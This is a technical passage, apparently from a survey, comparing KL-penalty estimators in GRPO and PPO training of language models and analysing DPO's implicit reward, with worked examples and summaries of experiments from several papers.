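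That advantage disappears when the trained model almost never produces a token to which the reference still gives substantial probability. If the trained probabilities of tokens A, B and C are 0.75, 0.249 and 0.001, K3 is below 0.08 for A and B but 194 for C, which appears about once in a thousand samples. K3's average is still correct, at 0.252, but its standard deviation is now 6.1, compared with 0.31 for K1. Liu and colleagues therefore reject the claim that K3 is strictly the better estimator, and note that its variance can be infinite.

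### The gradient of each estimate

A program can use each estimate in two places. In the reward, the estimate is a fixed number that multiplies $\nabla \log \pi$. In the loss, the program differentiates the estimate. Since the derivative of $\ell_t$ is $\nabla \log \pi$, the chain rule gives

$$\nabla \mathrm{K1}_t = \nabla \log \pi, \qquad \nabla \mathrm{K2}_t = \ell_t\, \nabla \log \pi, \qquad \nabla \mathrm{K3}_t = (1 - r_t)\, \nabla \log \pi.$$

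The three estimators have different average gradients over the trained model's samples. K1's average gradient is zero, so including K1 in the loss adds only noise to the gradient. K2's value is a slightly biased estimate of the token's reverse KL, but its average gradient equals the reverse KL's gradient because the weight on $\nabla \log \pi$ is the log-ratio.

For K3, the 1 in the bracket contributes nothing on average. In the remaining part, multiplying the trained model's probability by $r_t$ gives the reference model's probability, so an average over the trained model's tokens becomes an average over the reference model's:

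$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[-r_t\, \nabla \log \pi\big] = -\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[\nabla \log \pi\big] = \nabla\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi).$$

This is the gradient of the forward KL (Tang and Munos, who derive this gradient, call that direction "reverse"). So when a GRPO run logs K3, the logged value estimates the reverse KL, but the updates reduce the forward KL.

Each placement captures only one of the two product-rule terms. Differentiating the estimate captures the change in each token's value, and using it as a reward captures the change in how often the model writes the token. The table gives the penalty's expected gradient on the three logits for each case. Gradient descent subtracts β times these numbers.

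| | Token A | Token B | Token C | Gradient of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | 0.176 | −0.098 | −0.078 | reverse KL |
| K2 in the loss | 0.176 | −0.098 | −0.078 | reverse KL |
| K1 in the loss | 0 | 0 | 0 | nothing |
| K3 in the loss | 0.200 | −0.100 | −0.100 | forward KL |
| K3 in the reward | −0.024 | 0.002 | 0.022 | reverse KL minus forward KL |

Tang and Munos argue that the regularising effect of K3 in the loss is incidental. Multiplying the added term $r_t - 1$ by any constant λ leaves the estimate right on average, because the term averages to zero, but makes the gradient λ times that of the forward KL. Setting λ = 2 therefore doubles the penalty and setting λ = 0 removes it, even though the average estimate stays the same. They regard the design as a bug and name TRL and Open Instruct among the open-source projects it may affect.

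### Why K3 fails as a reward

With K3 in the reward, the update in the example makes A more probable and C less probable. The trained model already writes A more often and C less often than the reference does, so the penalty pushes it further from the reference.

This happens because K3 is never negative. K1 gives C a penalty of −0.693, which is in effect a bonus for writing a token that the model produces less often than the reference does. K3 gives C a penalty of 0.307, the highest of the three tokens, because the models disagree most on C. The policy gradient then makes C even less likely. K2 would have the same problem as a reward. A measure of disagreement is useful as a loss because its derivative shows how to reduce the disagreement, but as a reward it only discourages the tokens on which the models disagree.

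The last row of the table also shows the effect of minimizing the reverse KL minus the forward KL. This difference has no lower bound, because the forward KL grows without limit as the trained model's probability for a token approaches zero. The difference is −0.007 in the original example and −0.660 when the probability of C has fallen to 0.001.

Using K3 in both places gives the correct gradient, since its two rows add up to (0.176, −0.098, −0.078). By the product rule, the same is true of any unbiased estimator.

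### Small and large departures from the reference

With K3 in the loss, the weight on a token's gradient is $1 - r_t$, whereas the exact reverse-KL gradient has weight $\ell_t$. Liu and colleagues point out that $1 - r_t$ is the first-order approximation of $\ell_t$ around $r_t = 1$. If a token is 5 per cent more probable under the trained model than under the reference, K3's weight is 0.048 and the exact weight is 0.049. If it is 100 times as probable, the weights are 0.99 and 4.6, respectively. K3's weight can never exceed 1, so it barely increases if the token becomes even more probable relative to the reference. If the token is a hundredth as probable under the trained model, the weights are −99 and −4.6.

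These rare, heavy weights make the gradient noisy. When C has a probability of 0.001, K3 in the loss does almost nothing to raise it in 999 samples out of 1,000, and in the remaining sample it multiplies the token's gradient by −199. The variance of the weight equals the chi-squared divergence between the two models, which becomes very large when the trained model gives very low probability to tokens that are likely under the reference model.

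Combined with a reward, the two directions also lead to different final models. Under a forward-KL penalty, Tang and Munos give the best policy as

$$\pi^*_{\text{fwd}}(y) = \frac{\beta\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\lambda - \text{score}(y)},$$

where λ is now the constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. In the earlier example in which only C scores 1, C ends at 0.447 with β at 1, instead of 0.405 under the reverse KL. With β at 0.1, it ends at 0.922 instead of 0.9998. The forward penalty keeps 5 per cent for A and 3 per cent for B, because abandoning either would cost too much. The same β can therefore mean quite different penalties, which makes it hard to compare runs that differ in the estimator alone.

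Tang and Munos first tested the estimators on a table of 100 possible outputs, small enough to compute every gradient exactly. They drew the reference logits at random, added a second random vector to get the trained model's logits, and repeated each experiment 100 times. As the number of samples grew, the error of the correct gradient estimate kept falling, while the errors of K1 and K3 in the loss levelled off. When the only aim was to reduce the reverse KL, K3 in the loss reduced it more slowly than the correct gradient did. K1 in the loss increased the divergence, probably because its updates were pure noise and the weights drifted.

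They then added random rewards and measured the distance to the optimal policy under the reverse KL. The correct gradient reduced this distance, and more samples per update reduced it further. Putting K1 or K3 in the loss did not reduce it. With K3, the model instead approached the optimum of the forward-KL problem, as the formula predicts.

In language models, the difference depended on how far apart the two models were. Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on 7,500 problems from MATH, a set of competition mathematics questions, with β at 0.001. K3 in the loss and the correct token-level gradient produced similar curves of reward against divergence. These two curves were similar because the trained model stayed close to the reference, where the forward-KL and reverse-KL gradients are nearly equal. If the trained probabilities are 0.52, 0.29 and 0.19, for example, the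 forward-KL gradient is (0.0200, −0.0100, −0.0100) and the reverse-KL gradient is (0.0200, −0.0101, −0.0099). K1 in the loss produced the most divergence for each gain in reward, whatever the value of β.

To test the gradients when the policy is far from the reference, they distilled a 70-billion-parameter model into the 8-billion one, with the large model as the reference. The correct token-level gradient steadily lowered the reverse KL, whereas using K3 in the loss barely lowered it. Gradients that also penalise each token for later log-ratios lowered it faster, and reducing their noise sped this up further. The test measured only the reverse KL, which K3 in the loss does not minimise, so it shows that the gradients differ but not which student would be better at mathematics.

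### Four configurations on the same task

Shah and colleagues compared the final models after training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MATH with K1 or K3, in the reward or in the loss, at β values of 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1. The model sampled five answers per problem, each at most 1,024 tokens long, and each answer's baseline was the mean score of the other four. All samples came from the current model.

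K1 in the loss made training unstable for Llama at every β except 0.1. Qwen's training was stable at 0.05 but not at 1. The term's gradient is zero on average, so Shah and colleagues suspect that its noise causes the instability. Adding β times the log-probability to the loss has the same effect as subtracting β from every token's advantage. With β at 1, the leave-one-out advantages of 2/3 and −2/3 from the earlier four-answer example become −1/3 and −5/3, so each update lowers the probability of every sampled answer, including the correct ones. The updates point in the right direction only when averaged over very many samples.

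Liu and colleagues saw no such harm. Their runs with K1 in the loss, on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with β at 0.5, looked almost the same as runs without a penalty. The term did not regularise in either study, but the damage from its noise seems to depend on the model and the set-up.

K3 in the reward led to partial or complete collapse in both models at every β. K3 in the loss and K1 in the reward were stable, and both gave better scores with smaller β.

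Shah and colleagues then tested the stable configurations on two sets of mathematics problems and on college physics, chemistry and biology questions, which the models had not trained on. K1 in the reward did better than K3 in the loss throughout. For Qwen at β = 0.05, the average relative gain was 6.21 per cent on mathematics and 19.06 per cent on the sciences. For Llama, it was 15.94 per cent on mathematics and 3.65 per cent on the sciences. The evidence that a correct gradient helps a model generalise to new subjects therefore comes mainly from Qwen.

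A shorter test on Qwen, with β at 0.1 and 150 training steps, also included each estimator in the reward and the loss at once. K1 in the reward was best on mathematics, K3 in both places was best on the sciences, and both beat K3 in the loss alone. Adding the missing half of K3's gradient was enough to close the gap, which is good evidence that K3 itself is not the problem.

### Two differences in one comparison

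Moving from K3 in the loss to K1 in the reward replaces the forward KL with the reverse KL. It also penalizes each token for both its own log-ratio and those of all later tokens, whereas a per-token loss term penalizes it only for its own. Moving K3 from the loss to the reward makes both changes too, so the gains could come from either.

Adding a per-token K2 term to the loss would separate the effect of the KL direction from the effect of how the penalty is assigned to tokens, because it uses the reverse KL and still penalizes each token only for its own log-ratio. Shah and colleagues left K2 out because it is a biased estimate of the divergence, but the reason to include it is its gradient.

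Liu and colleagues recommend K2 in the loss and prove that it has the same expected gradient as K1 in the reward. Their proof treats the whole response as one action. This matters in code, which can square either the total log-ratio or each token's log-ratio. In the earlier four-token response, the log-ratios were 0.2, −0.1, 0.5 and 0.1. Squaring the total gives every token a weight of 0.7. K1 in the reward gives the tokens weights of 0.7, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.1, which produce the same expected gradient as squaring the total, with less noise. Squaring each token's log-ratio gives weights of 0.2, −0.1, 0.5 and 0.1, which leave out each token's effect on later log-ratios.

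K3 has a similar complication when a response has many tokens. Using K3 in the loss reduces the forward KL at each position after prefixes sampled from the trained model, whereas the forward KL between whole responses averages over prefixes sampled from the reference model. Tang and Munos observe that the summed gradient is not the gradient of any known divergence between the two models' responses.

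Some experiments vary only the direction. In Tang and Munos's distillation test, changing it made a large difference among the token-level gradients, and including the penalty on later tokens improved the result further. Liu and colleagues compared K2 and K3 as loss terms on about 7,300 mathematics problems. With K2, the model stayed closer to the reference, and its rewards and answer lengths varied less. Both penalties lowered the reward relative to training without a penalty, which is unsurprising at a β of 0.5.

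Zhang and Ba recommend nearly the opposite. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer questions with a search engine and measured its average accuracy on seven datasets. With their own token-level estimators, the forward KL reached 42.3 per cent and the reverse KL 36.4 per cent. They attribute the gap to entropy, the spread of the model's probabilities, which stayed higher under the forward KL for most of the training. Liu and colleagues found slightly more entropy with K2 than with K3. Shah and colleagues measured lower entropy with K1 in the reward than with K3 in the loss, but their lower-entropy model did better, so entropy alone evidently does not determine which direction is better.

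Zhang and Ba argue against penalizing a token for the log-ratios of later tokens. Their main experimental evidence is that WARP, an existing alignment method with a whole-response penalty, reached 10.6 per cent against 31.2 per cent for GRPO. WARP is a separate method, so the result does not isolate the effect of the penalty. Of the two recommendations, K1 in the reward has the more direct support for mathematics answers of about a thousand tokens. No experiment in these papers compares it with a token-level reverse KL on long agent tasks.

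### Samples from an older model

All these gradients assume that the samples come from the current model, but GRPO often takes several steps on one batch, and asynchronous training uses samples from copies that are many updates old. PPO's importance ratio applies to a penalty in the reward, as it does to the score, but not to a separate penalty in the loss. According to Liu and colleagues, implementations usually leave the loss penalty uncorrected.

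When the samples come from an older copy of the model, K1 in the loss goes from useless to harmful. Suppose the older copy gave A, B and C probabilities of 0.68, 0.21 and 0.11, and the model has since moved to 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The average of $\nabla \log \pi$ over the old samples is (−0.02, 0.01, 0.01) instead of zero. Descent then raises A and lowers B and C, so the model keeps moving away from the older copy. With K3 in the loss, the same samples only change the gradient from (0.2, −0.1, −0.1) to (0.209, −0.101, −0.108).

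The asynchronous runs by Shah and colleagues are consistent with this. They trained Qwen3-4B on Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target, at asynchrony levels of 5, 10 and 20, and Qwen2.5-7B on MATH at level 10. Training was stable with K1 in the reward or K3 in the loss, but not with K1 in the loss or K3 in the reward. On MATH, K1 in the reward again beat K3 in the loss in every evaluation, although none of the four configurations gives an unbiased gradient of the whole-response divergence when samples are stale.

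The standard correction multiplies each token's term by its importance ratio. Zhang and Ba apply this ratio, with a stop-gradient, to any of the sampled estimators. Liu and colleagues first convert the loss into the equivalent coefficient on $\nabla \log \pi$, for example $1 - r_t$ for K3, and then treat that coefficient like an advantage, applying PPO's ratio and clipping. Token-level importance ratios correct for how each token was sampled but not for how the prefix before it was sampled. Correcting for the whole response requires the product of all its token-level importance ratios, which Shah and colleagues consider too noisy for long responses.

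Tang and Munos cite work showing that the squared log-ratio of a whole response is the only such penalty that leaves the optimal policy unchanged whichever model generated the samples. At the optimum, all responses to a prompt have the same penalised reward. Subtracting that constant as a baseline gives each response a weight of zero, so even a badly unrepresentative set of samples does not push the policy away from the optimum.

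K3 is also unsuitable for whole-response penalties, for a different reason. In *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective*, Ou, Han and colleagues (2025) trained diffusion language models, which fill in masked tokens over several rounds instead of writing from left to right. These models don't provide a simple probability for each token given the earlier ones, so the team estimated a log-likelihood for the whole response. K3 contains the exponential of the difference between two such log-likelihoods, which can become very large for a long response. On Sudoku puzzles, training with K3 stalled at a low reward and training with K1 collapsed, while K2 was stable and reached the highest reward.

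### Estimators with the right value and the right gradient

Zhang and Ba propose estimators that avoid the choice between value and gradient. They use the factor $\pi / \mathrm{sg}(\pi)$, where sg marks a stop-gradient. The factor always equals 1, but its gradient is $\nabla \log \pi$. Multiplying it by the log-ratio under a stop-gradient gives K4, which has the value of K1 and the correct gradient for a token's reverse KL. Multiplying it by ordinary K3 gives K3++. By the product rule, the gradient of K3++ is the sum of the gradients K3 gives when used in the reward and when used in the loss, taken for each token separately.

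For the forward KL they define K5, which has exactly the same gradient as K3 when used in the loss and also estimates the forward KL correctly, so a run that uses K5 logs the divergence it reduces.

These estimators use only one token per position, although both models compute probabilities for the entire vocabulary. Storing all of those probabilities takes too much memory with vocabularies of 130,000 tokens or more. Zhang and Ba therefore compute the divergence exactly for the $k$ most probable tokens and estimate the rest from one extra token, drawn from outside that set. In the three-token example with $k = 1$, the exact part for A is 0.7 × 0.336 = 0.236. The extra token is B with probability 2/3 and C with probability 1/3, and its log-ratio is multiplied by 0.3, the total probability of B and C. The estimate is 0.114 if B is drawn and 0.028 if C is drawn, which averages to the exact divergence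 of 0.085, whereas K1 ranges from −0.693 to 0.336.

The plain sum has the right value, but for the reverse KL its gradient also shifts probability from the top $k$ tokens to the others. A correction term with a value of zero removes this effect. In the search experiments, however, a version of the reverse KL that kept the effect as an entropy bonus scored 42.5 per cent, compared with 36.4 per cent for the version with the unbiased gradient.

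The method also uses the running-average reference described earlier. Each update sets the reference's weights to η times their old values plus 1 − η times the trained model's weights. Zhang and Ba recommend η = 0.99 with an update every ten steps. The penalty pulls the trained model back toward this average in proportion to its distance from it, and too strong a pull overshoots. Training is stable as long as the learning rate times β times the largest curvature of the divergence is below 1 + η.

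On the search task, the moving reference alone raised GRPO's average from 31.2 to 34.8 per cent, and most of the remaining gain to 42.3 per cent came from replacing K3 with the top-$k$ forward KL. On six mathematics datasets, a 1.5-billion-parameter model improved from 50.3 to 52.8 per cent. Zhang and Ba needed a small positive β to prevent collapse when training all the weights, in contrast to the recipes that set it to zero. They used $k = 32$, and the extra token made little difference at that value, since the forward-KL average on the search task was 42.2 per cent without it.

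## The ratio as the implicit reward in DPO

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on a fixed set of comparisons, each made up of a prompt $x$, a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$. Unlike PPO and GRPO, it doesn't need fresh answers from the model in training or a score for each one. Its loss for each comparison depends on four log-likelihoods, those of the two responses under the trained model and under the reference. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) derives this loss from the same penalised objective as RLHF, but replaces the reward with the log-ratio.

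### From the optimal policy to a loss

The formula for the optimal policy gives the best model for a known reward. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

Any language model is therefore the optimal policy for some reward equal to β times its log-ratio plus $\beta \log Z(x)$, which depends only on the prompt. Nobody can compute this second term because $Z(x)$ is a sum over all possible responses.

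It disappears when two responses to the same prompt are compared. Reward models for RLHF usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is $\sigma(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Both rewards contain the same $\beta \log Z(x)$, so it cancels in the difference. Putting the model in training in place of $\pi^*$ and taking the negative log-likelihood of the human choices gives the DPO loss for one pair:

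$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta L(y_w) - \beta L(y_l)\big),$$

where $L(y)$ is again the log-ratio of the whole response. An ordinary reward model minimises the same loss with its own score in place of $\beta L(y)$, which is why people call $\beta L(y)$ the implicit reward.

In the earlier three-token example, where only C scored 1 and β was 1, the optimal policy raised the probability of C from 0.2 to 0.405. The implicit rewards of A, B and C are −0.295, −0.295 and 0.705. C leads the others by exactly 1, as in the original scores, but each implicit reward is 0.295 below its score. Adding 5 to all three scores would not change the optimal policy or the implicit rewards. The implicit reward can therefore rank responses to the same prompt, but a response with 0.7 on one prompt is not necessarily better than a response with 0.2 on another.

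The gradient of the loss is

$$-\beta\, \sigma\big(\beta L(y_l) - \beta L(y_w)\big)\big[\nabla \log \pi(y_w \mid x) - \nabla \log \pi(y_l \mid x)\big].$$

DPO differentiates the log-ratio directly, without a stop-gradient. This derivative averages to zero over the model's own samples, but in DPO the labels give it opposite signs for the two responses, so a gradient descent step raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. The gradient is scaled by a factor that starts at β/2, when both log-ratios are zero, and shrinks as the preferred response's log-ratio rises above the rejected one's. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model can degenerate without this weighting.

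Rafailov et al. first tested DPO on film reviews, with a sentiment classifier as the true reward. DPO reached a higher reward than PPO at every level of reverse KL from the reference model, even when PPO could use the classifier directly. On summaries of Reddit posts, GPT-4 preferred DPO's output to the human-written summary about 61 per cent of the time, against 57 per cent for PPO at its best sampling temperature. These results show that DPO trains good models, but separate tests are needed to show whether the log-likelihood ratio is a good reward model.

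### What one token's log-ratio measures

This derivation treats the whole response as a single action. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, repeat it one token at a time. Let $s_t$ be the state before token $t$, let $r(s_t, y_t)$ be the reward for the next token, and let $V^*(s_t)$ be the penalised reward that the optimal policy can expect from that state on. The formula for the optimal policy then applies at every state, with the token's reward plus the value of the next state in place of the score. Its constant $\beta \log Z$ becomes the value of the current state, so

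$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t)} = r(s_t, y_t) + V^*(s_{t+1}) - V^*(s_t).$$

The right-hand side is the token's reward plus the change in value it causes, which is an advantage. The usual advantage averages zero, but this one averages β times the reverse KL at that state because $V^*$ already includes the penalty.

In the earlier example of two-token responses, β was 0.5, AC scored 2, AD scored 0, and any response that began with B scored 1. The table shows two ways of dividing those scores between the tokens, along with the implicit rewards of the optimal policy.

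| | A | C after A | D after A | Total for AC | Total for AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole score on the last token | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| One point moved to A | 1 | 1 | −1 | 2 | 0 |
| β times the log-ratio | −0.039 | 1.075 | −0.925 | 1.036 | −0.964 |

Only responses that begin with A can score 2, but A has a slightly negative implicit reward because the penalty for reaching C gives A a little lower value than B. A token's implicit reward therefore depends on the token, what the optimal policy would do next, and the penalty for doing that.

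The rewards in the first two rows add up to the same total for every response, so they imply the same human choices between whole responses. They also have the same optimal policy, so the same row of log-ratios applies to both. The log-ratios for each response add up to 0.964 less than its score, and this constant is the value of the prompt.

The table shows an example of reward shaping, which adds $\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$ to each token's reward, where Φ is any function of the state that is zero at the start and the end. In this example, Φ is 1 after the token A. The additions cancel over a response, so neither the totals nor the optimal policy change. Since a sequence of tokens can arise in only one order, any two ways of dividing reward among tokens that give every response the same total differ by such a function. Therefore, no number of comparisons between whole responses can determine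 how much of the reward belongs to each token.

*Selective Preference Optimization via Token-Level Reward Function Estimation* (2024) assumes that a response's reward is a linear combination of token rewards, and interprets DPO as the best estimate of those token rewards. Many different sets of token rewards can produce the same response reward. Using the log-ratio as the token reward selects one of these sets by convention, and that set may not match what labellers cared about.

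The implicit reward of individual tokens can still be useful. *From r to Q* illustrates this with a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model trained with DPO on Reddit summaries. The team took a correct summary of a post about a job interview, changed the salary offer to 250k and the entry-level job to a management one, and computed the implicit reward of every token. The rewards changed noticeably at the two errors, while the other tokens kept similar values. This is a qualitative result from a few examples. Zhao, Wang and Wu (2026), in *Se-DPO*, cite a study that found large implicit rewards on punctuation and line breaks.

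A beam search experiment tests the token equation. If the equation holds, the response with the highest likelihood under a DPO model is also the one with the best penalised reward. Beam search looks for an approximation of this response by keeping several partial responses at once and extending the most probable. On 256 test prompts, using five beams instead of one raised the model's win rate against the preferred summaries by 10 to 15 per cent. With more beams, the responses became much longer and the win rate fell. The researchers interpret this as over-optimisation of a learned reward, since a more extensive search also finds more responses that the reward wrongly scores highly.

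### When both responses become less likely

The DPO loss depends only on the difference between the log-ratios of the preferred and rejected responses, so it can fall even when the preferred response becomes less probable. Suppose both responses have a log-likelihood of −20 under the reference model, and training lowers the preferred response to −24 and the rejected one to −30. Their log-ratios are then −4 and −10, so the margin between the implicit rewards has grown by 6β. With β at 0.1, the loss has dropped from 0.693 to 0.437, although the preferred response is now about 55 times less probable. The loss would be the same if the preferred response had risen to −18 and the rejected one had fallen to −24.

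Researchers call this likelihood displacement. The probabilities of all responses sum to 1, so any probability these two lose must go to other responses, which may not appear in the data. *From r to Q* warns that DPO can lower the likelihood of all its training data in favour of extrapolated responses.

The paper tracked the implicit rewards in two runs on the Reddit summaries. When the team fine-tuned the model on summaries before applying DPO, the implicit rewards of preferred and rejected responses both fell, while the margin between them grew. Without the fine-tuning, the average implicit reward showed little trend, and the rewards of preferred responses stayed above zero.

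Over text sampled from the reference model, the average log-ratio equals minus the forward KL divergence, KL(reference || trained model), so it is negative whenever the two models differ. DPO users often make the reference model by fine-tuning on the preferred responses alone. Those responses then resemble samples from the reference model, so their average log-ratio has to fall as training moves the model away from the reference.

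A fall can happen even at the exact optimum and without any such fine-tuning. In the three-token example, suppose we draw many pairs of responses independently from the reference and label them by the Bradley–Terry model, choosing at random when the scores tie. Under the optimal policy, the implicit reward averages −0.02 for the preferred responses and −0.17 for the rejected ones. The preferred response is often A or B because the reference rarely writes C. A falling curve for preferred responses therefore doesn't prove a fault. But this argument covers only averages. It is not a reason to expect a fall as large as the one from −20 to −24, and it doesn't determine which other responses gain probability.

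A preference dataset usually has only one label per pair, so the loss also sets no upper limit on the margin. The loss for each pair is $-\log \sigma(\text{margin})$, which keeps falling towards zero as the margin grows, and the weight on the gradient shrinks but never reaches zero. A larger β makes a given log-ratio count for more, but it doesn't limit the margin either. If many people had judged the same pair and 73 per cent chose $y_w$, the loss would be lowest at a margin of 1, because σ(1) is about 0.73.

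The margin can grow much further through the rejected response than through the preferred one. A log-likelihood cannot exceed zero, so the log-ratio of the preferred response in the example can reach at most 20. The rejected response's log-likelihood has no lower bound, so an enormous margin can only come from making that response ever less likely. In RLHF, the reward model's loss has the same shape, but its scores stay fixed once reinforcement learning starts, so the KL penalty still limits how far the policy moves. DPO has no second stage in which a penalty is weighed against fixed scores.

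In *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) took Zephyr-7B, which already had DPO training, and trained it further on about 10,000 of the same comparisons. They tested it on AlpacaEval 2, where a judge model compares its answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo. The win rate, corrected for length because judges tend to favour long answers, rose from 12.7 to 13.4 per cent after one more round and fell to 5.0 per cent after two. The team suspects overfitting and stale data. A Llama model in the same test did not collapse, and the team did not record likelihoods, so the failure can't be attributed to displacement in particular.

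### Ranking responses outside the training data

An explicit and an implicit reward model can start from the same language model and train on the same pairs with the same loss. The explicit model adds one linear layer, which turns the network's internal representation of the finished response into a score. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (Lin, Seto and colleagues, 2024) compared how often each type ranks the preferred response above the rejected one.

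The experiments used two Gemma models and Mistral-7B. Each model was trained on one of three preference datasets, then tested on held-out pairs from that dataset and on five other datasets. On the held-out pairs, the explicit reward model won 52 per cent of the comparisons, about equal to the implicit reward. On the other datasets, it won more than 90 per cent, and the implicit reward's accuracy was 3 per cent lower on average and 7 per cent lower at worst.

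The implicit reward did worse in two further tests, in which Lin and colleagues changed only the prompts or only the responses. In the first, they trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of news articles. In the second, they kept the prompts of UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, and replaced the responses with text from Llama-3-8B models, labelled by GPT-4.

Lin and colleagues measured how a model ranks text from other sources, while an experiment in the original DPO paper measured the text a model writes. In that experiment, a DPO model trained on Reddit summaries wrote better news summaries than a PPO model did, with win rates of 36 and 26 per cent against the human-written ones. The two results are compatible because a model can write good summaries and still rank text from other sources badly.

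*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) shows that an implicit reward model can learn to rank responses correctly without learning to generate good ones. This rules out one suggested explanation for why it does worse than an explicit reward model, namely that it must learn to write good responses while the explicit model only has to recognise them. The implicit reward depends on how much a response's probability has changed from the reference model's, not on how large it is. To rank every correct response above every incorrect one by a margin δ, the total probability of the correct responses need not grow by more than a factor of $e^{\delta/\beta}$, which is about 22,000 when δ is 1 and β is 0.1. If the reference model produces a correct answer once in a trillion samples, the trained model can rank answers perfectly and still produce a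 correct one only about once in 45 million.

They confirmed this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a graph that visit every point once and return to the start. Such a route is easy to check but, as far as anyone knows, hard to find in general. A one-billion-parameter Pythia model, trained to tell valid routes from invalid ones, reached a test accuracy of 99.3 per cent as an implicit reward model and 98.0 per cent as an explicit one. The implicit model generated no valid routes.

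Razin and colleagues instead attribute the weakness to the implicit reward's dependence on the specific tokens in a response. An explicit reward model computes its score from the network's internal representation of the response, so raising the score of one response also raises the scores of others with similar representations. An implicit reward is a sum of token log-ratios, and training raises it by making those tokens more likely. The reward for a paraphrase that uses other tokens may not rise, and may even fall.

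The softmax alone can cause such a loss. Suppose a model gives tokens A, B and C probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and A and C are synonyms. A small gradient step on the logits to raise the log-probability of C lowers that of A by 0.26 units for every 1.34 units that C gains, because the probabilities must sum to 1. The similarity in meaning between A and C does not affect this calculation. In a real network, similar contexts share weights, which can offset this direct effect of the softmax.

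To test the mechanism, the team trained implicit and explicit reward models on UltraFeedback, using six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. They tested the results on the original test set, three versions of it with paraphrased or translated responses, two mathematics datasets and one code dataset. The implicit models were less robust to paraphrase and translation than the explicit models, and tended to do worse on the original test set. On mathematics and code they did as well or better. The weakness is therefore narrower than Lin and colleagues' results alone would suggest, since new wording affects implicit models more than a new subject does, although the two often change together.

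### Scoring the model's own answers

The most favourable setting for an implicit reward should be text that the model itself wrote, on familiar prompts. The method of Chen and colleagues, which they call DICE, works in that setting. Each round has four steps:

1. The current model writes 16 responses to each prompt.
2. The program scores each response by β times its log-ratio, minus a penalty α for every character.
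3. The highest-scoring and lowest-scoring responses form a new pair.
4. DPO trains on a mixture of new pairs and original ones, with the current model as the new reference.

The reference in step 2 is the model from the previous round. From the second round on, the score measures only the latest round's changes, not the total distance from the first reference.

After two rounds, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 12.7 to 20.7 per cent for Zephyr-7B, and from 18.2 to 27.6 per cent for a Llama-3-8B model. Prompting the same models to grade their own answers gave win rates of 14.1 and 21.8 per cent. The gains did not continue past three rounds.

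The character penalty accounts for much of the result. Without it, the winning response was on average 1,031 characters longer than the losing one, and the team searched for the α that brings this difference close to zero. After one round on new pairs alone, Zephyr's win rate was 18.9 per cent with the penalty. With only the plain implicit reward, it was 13.3 per cent, an improvement of less than one point over the starting model.

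Chen and colleagues also compared the implicit reward with explicit reward models on 500 pairs of Zephyr's responses. The implicit reward agreed with GPT-4o's preference 69.8 per cent of the time. A reward model trained on the same comparisons agreed 62.4 per cent of the time, and an outside model trained on 555,000 comparisons agreed 65.6 per cent of the time. The 4.2-point lead over the outside model is modest for a sample of 500.

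Lin and colleagues ran a similar loop with Gemma-2B and, unlike DICE, found that an explicit reward model worked better than the implicit reward. Two rounds raised the win rate from 10.1 to 13.9 per cent with the explicit model, but only to 11.1 per cent with the implicit reward. Their loop used prompts from outside the reward model's training data, while DICE reused prompts from the original dataset and corrected for length. Either difference could explain the disagreement, and neither paper includes an experiment that separates them.

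### The implicit reward as a teacher for each token

An implicit reward covers every token in the vocabulary at each position, including those the model did not sample. *AlignDistil*, by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), makes use of all of them. The method first trains a DPO model with coefficient $\beta_0$, then puts its implicit reward into the RLHF objective as the score. At each position the objective now contains $\beta_0$ times the DPO model's log-ratio minus β times the trained model's. Collecting the terms gives a KL divergence from the trained model to a teacher with the logits

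$$z^* = \frac{\beta_0}{\beta}\, z_{\text{DPO}} + \Big(1 - \frac{\beta_0}{\beta}\Big) z_{\text{ref}}.$$

When $\beta_0$ is larger than β, the teacher lies on the line from the reference model through the DPO model, past the DPO model. Training can then minimise a divergence over the whole vocabulary instead of using a policy gradient on one sampled token.

Zhang and colleagues present the two objectives as equivalent, which is exactly true for a single token. In a longer response, turning the teacher's logits into probabilities introduces a constant at each position that depends on the earlier tokens, and the distillation loss omits these constants. Suppose the reference starts with A or B equally often and writes C after A 10 per cent of the time, and the DPO model differs only in writing C after A 50 per cent of the time. If $\beta_0$ is twice β, the best policy for the RLHF objective starts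 with A 74 per cent of the time, but the teacher starts with A only 50 per cent of the time. The distilled model therefore learns to write C more often after A, but not to start with A more often.

The final method replaces the reference in the implicit reward with a second DPO model, trained on the same pairs with the labels swapped. On 1,000 test pairs from UltraFeedback, the ordinary implicit reward ranked 69.5 per cent correctly, an explicit reward model 71.2 per cent and the contrast of the two DPO models 71.3 per cent. These gaps are small given the standard error of about 1.4 points on each figure. The difference was clearer in the trained models, whose length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 were 16.5 per cent with the ordinary reward and 19.5 per cent with the contrast, compared with 14.4 per cent for DPO alone and 18.1 per cent for PPO.

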